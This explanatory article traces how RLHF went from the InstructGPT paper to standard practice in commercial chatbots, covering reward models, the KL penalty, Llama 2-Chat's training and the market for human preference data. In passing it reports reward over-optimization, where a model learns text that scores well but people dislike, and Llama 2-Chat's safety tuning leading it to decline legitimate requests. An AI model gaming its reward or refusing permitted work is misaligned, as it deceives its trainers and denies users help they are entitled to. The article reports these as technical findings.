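# How RLHF became a standard commercial product technique after ChatGPT

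## How RLHF works and where it stood when ChatGPT launched

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method began in AI safety research, where it was first applied to simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, and within about two years RLHF was a routine step in building commercial chatbots.

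OpenAI published the closest thing to a public blueprint for ChatGPT eight months before launching it. The paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, into a set of instruction-following models called InstructGPT. The method has three steps, and most later methods either shorten it or replace one of its parts.

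### What a base model does

GPT-3 is a base model, which means its developers trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage. It assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats.

Nothing in that training distinguishes a request from any other text. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a recipe for stuffed zucchini and told it to make a shopping list from the recipe. GPT-3 instead wrote the next line of the recipe, about baking the dish uncovered at 350 degrees. It responded to a request in French for a story about a time-traveling frog with three more story assignments in French, and to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options. These responses are all plausible continuations of a web page, but they are useless as answers. Jan Leike, one of the two leads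 of the InstructGPT team, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 looks for a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage."

GPT-3 often had the ability already. Users could draw it out by putting a few worked examples before the request, and two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best such prefix. In its announcement of the research, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since the added training used less than 2% of the compute and data used to train the original model.

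### Step one: supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them partly by testing how well they handled sensitive material. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training goal is still next-token prediction, but on text in which a good answer always follows the request.

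OpenAI had few realistic prompts to train on at first, because plain instructions did not work on GPT-3 and people seldom typed them. Raters therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on those and offered it to customers in January 2021. It then collected the prompts customers typed into its test page, where it notified them that it might train on what they typed. Raters wrote more than 11,000 of the about 13,000 prompts in the final SFT set.

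The next step gets around a limit of demonstrations. Each demonstration shows the model one good answer and no bad ones, so the model can't learn from it which of its own mistakes matter most. Writing an answer also takes a person longer than choosing between two.

### Step two: the reward model

In the second step, the SFT model generated several answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them. OpenAI used these rankings, called preference data, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

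The link between scores and choices is a formula that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives under its usual name, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

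Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For one prompt with $K$ answers, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the rater's ranking, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. Training averages this quantity over all the prompts.

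Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance of the rater's actual choice. The loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the loss 0.69, and if they were reversed, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes hardest on the comparisons the model gets wrong. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the raters' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

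Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons. Raters ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time, and a ranking of $K$ answers gives a comparison for every pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total (6 for four answers, 36 for nine). About 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which OpenAI discarded. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its training examples at the expense of new ones) in a single pass. They instead kept each prompt's pairs together, and the fraction in front of the formula averages over them.

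The reward model correctly predicted which answer a rater would prefer 69.6% of the time for raters whose choices it had not trained on, and 72.4% of the time for raters in its training group. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have. It still disagreed with the rater more than a quarter of the time.

### Step three: PPO with a KL penalty

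In the last step, the SFT model writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the SFT model's parameters so that answers that score higher than expected become more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and the model wrote about 256,000 answers during training, or roughly eight per prompt.

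Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model has seen mostly the sort of answer that the SFT model writes, and its scores for anything very different are extrapolation. A model that trains only to raise the score will sooner or later find text that scores well and that people dislike. The usual name for this is over-optimization. The remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting point, the KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The full objective, which training drives up, is

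$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim \text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model assigns to it. $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model.

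OpenAI used $\beta = 0.02$. If the tuned model makes each token of a 100-token answer about 1.65 times as likely as the SFT model did, the log ratio for the whole answer is about 50, because the logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5. The penalty is then 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, which would cancel the whole advantage of the better answer in the example above. Ouyang and colleagues also tried other values of $\beta$. Human ratings of the model were poor with no penalty and with one a hundred times larger, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

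PPO itself limits how far the model can move in any one update. This is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which limits the model's total distance from the SFT model over all updates.

The last term in the objective, with weight $\gamma$, adds next-token training on GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI included it because the tuned model had got worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". Increasing the KL penalty did not fix this.

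RLHF is awkward to engineer because a single run involves four networks: the model in training, the frozen SFT model, the reward model, and a network that estimates what score to expect.

### What InstructGPT achieved

The main test was again human preference. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the contest-winning prefix 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

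Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias in these numbers. The raters who judged the models had also supplied the training data, but a fresh group of raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts had been written for an instruction-following model, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The numbers measure preference on OpenAI's own customer traffic, nearly half of which was open-ended writing, so they are not a general measure of quality.

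Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model shows more about what RLHF adds than comparing it with GPT-3. From worst to best, raters ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. This is not quite a before-and-after measurement, since the PPO runs started from a more lightly trained SFT model than the one in the comparison. Training on demonstrations improved on GPT-3, and training on comparisons added a further large gain.

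Automatic tests give a more mixed picture. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples of the task except in the TruthfulQA prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with original data mixed in (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
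| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| Toxicity score when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |

The automatic scoring behind the first row overstated PPO's gains, as two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out to the researchers, who thank them in the acknowledgments. Human graders found improvements that were "small but significant". In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often". The evidence is firmer for tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source text. On these tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

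The second and third rows show the alignment tax. PPO alone lowered the model's reading-comprehension score by a third, and mixing in the original data restored most of the loss. On toxicity, SFT did about as well as PPO, and the advantage over GPT-3 disappeared when the prompt didn't ask the model to be respectful. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

Some failures came from the raters' instructions. During training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting model would give tips on shoplifting to anyone who asked. It also hedged too much, perhaps because OpenAI had told raters to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

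The result was commercially interesting because it required little extra computation. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), while SFT took 4.9 and PPO took 60. By adding less than a fiftieth to the original computation, OpenAI got a model that suited its customers' prompts far better. The researchers concluded that spending money on this kind of training was more effective than spending it on larger models.

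### The work that led there

Little about the method was new in 2022. Paul Christiano and colleagues had published its basic form in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2019 an OpenAI team that included Christiano applied it to a language model, GPT-2, to make it continue text in a chosen style.

Summarization came next, in 2020. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the sequence that InstructGPT would follow: train a model to imitate human summaries, collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use reinforcement learning against that reward model. The researchers trained on Reddit posts. When they tried the 6.7-billion-parameter model on news articles, people rated its summaries above the human-written reference summaries, even after an adjustment for length.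 InstructGPT's main contribution was to apply the method to whatever customers asked for, rather than to a single task.

Outsiders found the three-step recipe harder to follow than it looked. In 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues became the first to openly reproduce the way the summarization results improved with model size, and they listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

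Other labs were also using RLHF by 2022. In April of that year Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, followed in September with a dialogue model called Sparrow. Both were research systems. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the three-step recipe was the widely accepted way to finish training a language model around the time ChatGPT came out.

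RLHF had barely reached the market, however. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for paying customers in January 2022 and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. According to a footnote in the announcement, the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method." Many people missed this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is partly an apology from someone who had spent months explaining the oddities of one of these models, text-davinci-002, as effects of RLHF. OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

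The first model on OpenAI's paid service to be trained with PPO seems to have been text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared it with its predecessor. Scale had supplied the human feedback, so it had an interest in a favorable result, but its findings were mixed. The new model was much better at classifying reviews when given no examples and slightly worse when given some, and its summaries were about 65% longer.

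### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared two days later as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch post that it had trained the model with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI changed the InstructGPT method only where conversation required it. For the SFT step, human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it in. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO, and went through the process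 several times. OpenAI gave no figures for the number of trainers or the size of the datasets, and published no comparison between the SFT model and the final one. RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT is therefore open to argument in a way that its contribution to InstructGPT is not.

In its ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". One sample in the post shows a user asking about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then answered as if he had made the trip.

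In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT wrote too much, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also said the model sometimes stated falsehoods confidently, partly because this kind of reinforcement learning had "no source of truth." The reward came from a prediction of what trainers would like.

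## Which companies trained chat models with RLHF in 2023

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, RLHF was still rare in industry outside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, though other teams were working on it. In December, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a paper on ways to upgrade finished models, listed SFT and RLHF as "now standard practices" for making models follow instructions. Neither judgment rests on a count of companies, but Meta and Google had both published descriptions of RLHF in commercial chat models by the end of the year, so its use had spread. The amount of public information about it varies greatly by company.

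### What separates an RLHF-tuned product from other chatbots

You can turn a base model into a rough chatbot by putting a chat prompt before the user's message, such as a few lines of conversation with a helpful assistant, which the model then continues. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, but SFT and RLHF do.

A product is preference-tuned if its training used people's choices between two answers, and SFT-only otherwise. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) defines the preference-tuned class to include methods without reinforcement learning. A preference-tuned product counts as RLHF-tuned only if those choices trained a reward model and the chat model then learned from the reward model's scores.

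By this test, the best-known open chatbots of spring 2023 were not RLHF products. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, released on 13 March, by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Vicuna's developers released it on 30 March after training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. The software company Databricks released Dolly on 12 April after training it on 15,000 examples written by its employees. The chat version of Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, also used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

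Alpaca and Vicuna are harder to classify because they imitated models that had gone through RLHF, and they probably picked up some of the style that OpenAI's raters had favored. Dolly did not imitate such models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Lambert lists Dolly at 3.28, a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca at 4.53 and Vicuna above 6. The models also differ in their base models and amount of training data, so the raters' preferences are only one possible explanation for the gap in scores.

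StableVicuna, released on 28 April, was trained with RLHF. Its developers used PPO and public datasets, including Anthropic's preference data, and Lambert calls it the first RLHF model among the open chatbots. So the method had spread beyond the large laboratories by then, at least as an experiment.

### The record by company

The best evidence of adoption is a technical paper that describes the data and the training. A company's statement that it used RLHF, without details, establishes little beyond that fact. The developers of Xwin-LM, an open-weight model from September 2023, described it as "trained with RLHF" but, as Lambert notes, published no details or paper. Press reports are weaker evidence still, because a reporter can easily confuse what a company wrote about a method with how it trained a product.

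For companies outside China, the record looks like this:

| Company | Chat product | Launch in 2023 | What is public about its preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March | OpenAI confirmed RLHF and withheld most details |
| Anthropic | Claude | March | A research paper on combining human and AI feedback; general statements about the product |
| Google | Bard (on PaLM 2 from May) | March | Outside researchers' accounts of preference tuning |
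| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July | Data volumes, formulas, settings and results |
| Google | Gemini | December | The stages of training and some results |
| Mistral | Mixtral Instruct | December | DPO, so preference tuning without RLHF |

OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF, but declined to describe the data or the training method, citing competition and safety. By then it had managers for human data, which about 40 contractors had produced for InstructGPT. The report's credits list a human data lead, two product managers and an operations manager for human data, and a reward model lead.

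OpenAI described one addition to the InstructGPT recipe. During RLHF, the model also received rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that graded its answers against a written rubric. The classifiers could reward it for refusing a harmful request in the desired style or for answering a harmless one.

Claude is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* describes a method that "partially replaces" RLHF. A model judged answers against a short list of principles, which removed the need for human labels of harmfulness, but people still supplied about 135,000 comparisons, alongside about 183,000 from the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity*, an article about the written principles behind Claude, lists Anthropic's reasons for not using RLHF, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Claude was trained without it.

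According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), earlier Claude models also used Constitutional AI. In 2025, Anthropic listed human feedback alongside Constitutional AI for Claude 4. Lambert includes Claude among the models that relied on RLHF, "both on and off the record". The 2023 versions of Claude were therefore most likely trained with RLHF for helpfulness and with AI feedback instead of human feedback on harm, though this is an inference from research papers and later products.

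Evidence that Google trained Bard with RLHF is also indirect. Lambert puts Bard on the same list, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on its own chat model, groups it with ChatGPT and Claude as heavily tuned to human preferences. None of these researchers was documenting Google's training first-hand. Google's later report on Gemini says only that Bard on PaLM 2 had "an older post-training recipe".

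There is good evidence that Google trained Gemini with RLHF. *Gemini* (2023), which Google revised after the December launch, describes much the same three steps as InstructGPT. Google then repeated the cycle, addressing weaknesses in the reward model as the chat model's training exposed them.

On questions about images, Google found that side-by-side ratings favored a model trained with SFT and RLHF over one trained with SFT alone by 0.223 ± 0.06 points, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The gain was modest but clear, and the base model was not a confounding factor. Google kept the same stages for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) but spent more computation on reinforcement learning and added verifiable rewards.

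Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, had a reward model by March 2024, when Lambert and his colleagues tested it. This makes it plausible that Cohere used RLHF, but doesn't show how the company trained its 2023 products.

### Llama 2-Chat: collecting the comparisons

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is the most openly documented commercial chat model trained with RLHF in 2023. Meta released it in July in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies. It published the training method but not the preference data or the reward models, so outsiders could not repeat the training.

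Meta began training Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Touvron and colleagues replaced millions of public examples with 27,540 written by raters for Meta, and the results improved. They then compared human answers with the SFT model's answers on 180 examples. The model's answers were often just as good, which suggested that the money would be better spent on having raters compare answers for RLHF.

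For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. The rater also recorded how strong the preference was on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings like InstructGPT's so that it could cover more varied prompts. The two answers came from different versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines, and in the safety tasks they tried to provoke bad answers.

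Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, partly because Meta kept adding raters and they became faster. The total was 1,418,091. Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects that this many would cost millions of dollars at market rates. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which Meta also used, together had about 166,000 comparisons.

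Meta collected data in batches because each round of tuning changes how the chat model writes, making its answers less like those the reward model was trained on. Before each new round, Meta had raters compare answers from the latest version. The comparisons became harder as the model improved, and raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal.

### Two reward models and one score

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. A detailed guide to making a bomb, for example, is helpful to the person who asked for it but unsafe. Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they had the same background knowledge as the model they were scoring.

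The loss was the InstructGPT one with a margin $m$ added:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the rater's preference was stronger. In the earlier example, the preferred answer scored 2 and the other scored 1, so the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the rater marked the preferred answer "significantly better" and the margin for that level is 1, the loss becomes 0.69, and training pushes harder to separate the scores. In a test on helpfulness data, a margin of this size raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

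An extra term in the safety reward model's loss trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This made a larger difference, raising the share of unsafe answers the model caught at a fixed threshold from 73.0% to 90.4%.

The final reward models agreed with raters as follows:

| Test | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% | 58.6% |
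| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 80.7% | 64.6% | – |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 89.9% | 94.3% | – |

The overall figures are lower than the roughly 70% OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, but Meta's tests included many near-ties, while OpenAI had discarded ties. On the pairs raters found hardest to tell apart, each model was right only about 55% of the time on its own task, barely better than chance. Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for training.

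Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, with a rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model's answer to a request for a pie recipe scores 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, the reward is the helpfulness score, 0.7. If the request is for bomb instructions and has a safety tag, only the safety score counts, however useful the answer is. Averaging the two scores could have let a very helpful answer make up for being dangerous.

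On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers were flagged. This is presumably why the rule also uses tags on the prompts. Meta then rescaled the combined scores and subtracted a KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, including a 34-billion-parameter model that it held back for further safety testing.

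### Five rounds of training

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4 it relied on rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. In this method, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers use ordinary SFT to train the model on the highest-scoring answer.

PPO takes one answer per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from the updated model. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt from the same starting model. Meta repeated the process with new versions of the model, so the two methods differed less in practice.

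After V4, Meta ran PPO on a model that had already gone through rejection sampling. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, with a batch size of 512. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours, compared with 14 weeks for data collection.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated its own samples for rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's best answers, so some of their ability came from imitating it.

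Meta trained V3 only on answers sampled from V2, which made it worse than earlier versions at writing rhymes. Meta largely fixed this by adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training set.

Early RLHF versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to play a certain character. In Meta's test, the model could still refer to such an instruction 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. The researchers fixed this with a method they called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message while generating training answers, then removed it from all but the first message before training on them. Afterwards the model passed the test every time, up to the twentieth turn.

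### What the rounds gained

Meta tracked each version of Llama 2-Chat by its win rate against ChatGPT. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Writing in Interconnects about Meta's chart of these results, Lambert saw only a small further gain from PPO at the end.

These scores are weak evidence on their own because the chat model was trained to score well on the same reward models, so Touvron and colleagues also evaluated it in other ways. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version had a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT.

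Human raters judged the model less favorably. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters agreed least when the models were close in quality, as these were. The paper's phrase "on par with ChatGPT" is a fair summary for everyday conversation.

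Llama 2-Chat did much better against open models. The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of comparisons with similarly sized Vicuna and Falcon models. This can't be credited to RLHF alone, because the base models and SFT data also differed.

Automatic tests have a similar limitation, because they compare the 70-billion-parameter base model with the finished chat model, and SFT and RLHF both contributed to the changes. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 50.2% to 64.1%, and the share of toxic outputs on another test fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. ChatGPT scored 78.5% on TruthfulQA, so Meta's model trailed it there despite parity in human preference. Meta also acknowledged that its safety tuning sometimes led the model to decline legitimate requests.

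### Why companies copied the recipe

Meta said it used RLHF because a good base model was not enough to make a good product. Touvron and colleagues wrote that public base models already matched GPT-3, but that none was a suitable substitute for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. They attributed the difference to heavy tuning on human preferences, which made those products easier to use and safer.

Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred SFT, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved effective for its cost and the time it took. They explained that even skilled raters vary in how well they write, and a model trained on their answers learns to imitate the poor ones too. Such a model is also limited by the ability of the best writers among them. But people can still judge between two answers that are better than anything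 they could write themselves. Google's researchers also found that for many abilities, comparing answers was easier than writing an ideal one.

Touvron and colleagues went further and suggested that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models. The evidence for this is weaker. Their main illustration is a chart in which the worst answers gradually disappear between the SFT model and the later RLHF versions, but a reward model scored the answers.

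OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF, so companies probably didn't adopt the technique to improve exam performance. RLHF considerably improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA results, but post-training made the model's stated probabilities a less accurate guide to whether its answers were correct.

OpenAI's InstructGPT results had already shown that RLHF could greatly increase people's preference for a model's responses. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* expresses those results in terms of model size. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved rater preference by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and RLHF then improved it by more than a 130-fold increase would have. The paper multiplies the two to estimate a combined gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute. This estimate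 assumes that the two gains are independent, and it applies only to preference.

Competition with ChatGPT very likely mattered too, though this is an inference. Meta compared every version with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had published most of the method before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. Meta's paper then reduced the uncertainty for everyone else by confirming techniques that, in Lambert's words, competitors had "rumored to use, but not disclosed." Anthropic called RLHF the "current industry standard" in an undated leaflet promoting Constitutional AI.

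The published recipe was still hard to carry out. Lambert thought that one to three people could release a good SFT model, but that RLHF like Meta's would need at least six to ten, plus contracts and close working relationships with outside data companies. In May 2024, after simpler methods had made preference tuning much more accessible, he told Stanford students that researchers outside industry still lacked the human data to do RLHF the way companies did.

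## Preference data as a product for sale

AI companies buy much of their human data, which outside researchers lacked, from vendors that recruit and manage raters. OpenAI hired some of its InstructGPT raters through Scale AI, one of these vendors. The largest vendors now take in more than a billion dollars a year, only part of it from selling raters' choices between two chatbot answers.

### What a lab buys

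The main products are easiest to compare through an example. Suppose a lab wants its model to review rental contracts.

| Product | What the lab receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt and a person's answer to it | A lawyer's own review of a contract |
| Pairwise comparison | A person's choice between two model answers | The second review is better than the first |
| Rubric score | A list of criteria and a grade on each | Finds the hidden fee: yes. Cites the right clause: no |
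| Adversarial prompt | An attempt to provoke a bad answer | A request to disguise an illegal term |
| Expert-written task | A hard piece of professional work, with an ideal answer or a rubric | Find the conflicts among twelve leases |
| Training environment | Simulated software, tasks and a way to check the result | Renew a lease in a copy of a landlord's software |

Labs use demonstrations for the SFT step and comparisons to train the reward model. Meta's raters also wrote adversarial prompts for Llama 2-Chat. Expert-written tasks and training environments became important later, as labs tried to get models to do longer tasks. According to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, some labs design the environments themselves and ask vendors to fill them with tool calls, rubrics and reward functions.

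Labs wanted these newer products because a model can learn only a limited amount from comparisons. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the vendors, calls data about which chatbot answers people prefer "a crude signal". Models that learned from such ratings got good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor, a vendor that specializes in experts. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether a program runs. The labs therefore paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in other fields.

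Preference data is harder to check than the labeled images that vendors were already selling. A box around a pedestrian in a photograph is usually right or wrong, so a vendor can mix in photographs with known answers and count a worker's mistakes. A comparison of two essays seldom has a known answer. OpenAI's raters agreed only about 73% of the time, and a rater in the minority may simply have different taste.

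Preference data also goes out of date faster than image labels, because each new version of a model writes differently. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried and failed to reuse one model's preference data for another under a small paid contract. Vendors benefit because a lab that keeps improving its model has to keep buying data.

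Chatbot users supply free feedback when they click a thumbs-up button, but a click usually rates one answer, and the reward-model loss is computed from two answers to the same prompt. Users also choose when to click and what standard to apply. A lab can instead pay raters to compare answers on a particular topic, such as drug interactions, and to follow written guidelines.

### From order to delivery

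An order begins when someone at a lab wants a model to improve at something. At OpenAI, a central data team manages the vendors, according to The Information. At some other labs, individual teams or researchers make their own deals, and Anthropic has tried many startups. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

The vendor then recruits workers. 凤凰网's feature describes one, under the pseudonym Katya, whom Mercor recruited after an interview with an AI system called Melvin. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor then added her to a chat channel where several hundred people were already working.

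Each worker wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a long list of criteria that define one. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya never learned which lab was buying the data, because managers called it only "the client".

The project stopped after she had worked on it for two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation several days later. Mercor soon offered her another job, grading real conversations between users and a chatbot on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

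Buyers can test the data with an ablation, in which they train a model with and without it and compare the results, since the vendor's own review does not establish whether the data is good. Chinese labs now run this test on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help, according to Z Finance's investigation *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

Buyers have reason to check the data they receive. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order (about $740,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work earned only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or less than 50 cents. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding, so a buyer who inspected only the first batch would have found nothing wrong.

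Automatic checks don't remove the problem, because people have to write them. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with built-in tests. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors, an inspection of 138 of the tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

Vendors generally deliver preference data in rounds. Lambert notes in Interconnects that this lets a lab train on the first batches and check whether the model is improving before the rest arrive. Meta's 14 weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat followed this pattern, and Llama 3.1, its 2024 successor, used six rounds.

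### What the comparisons for Llama 2 cost

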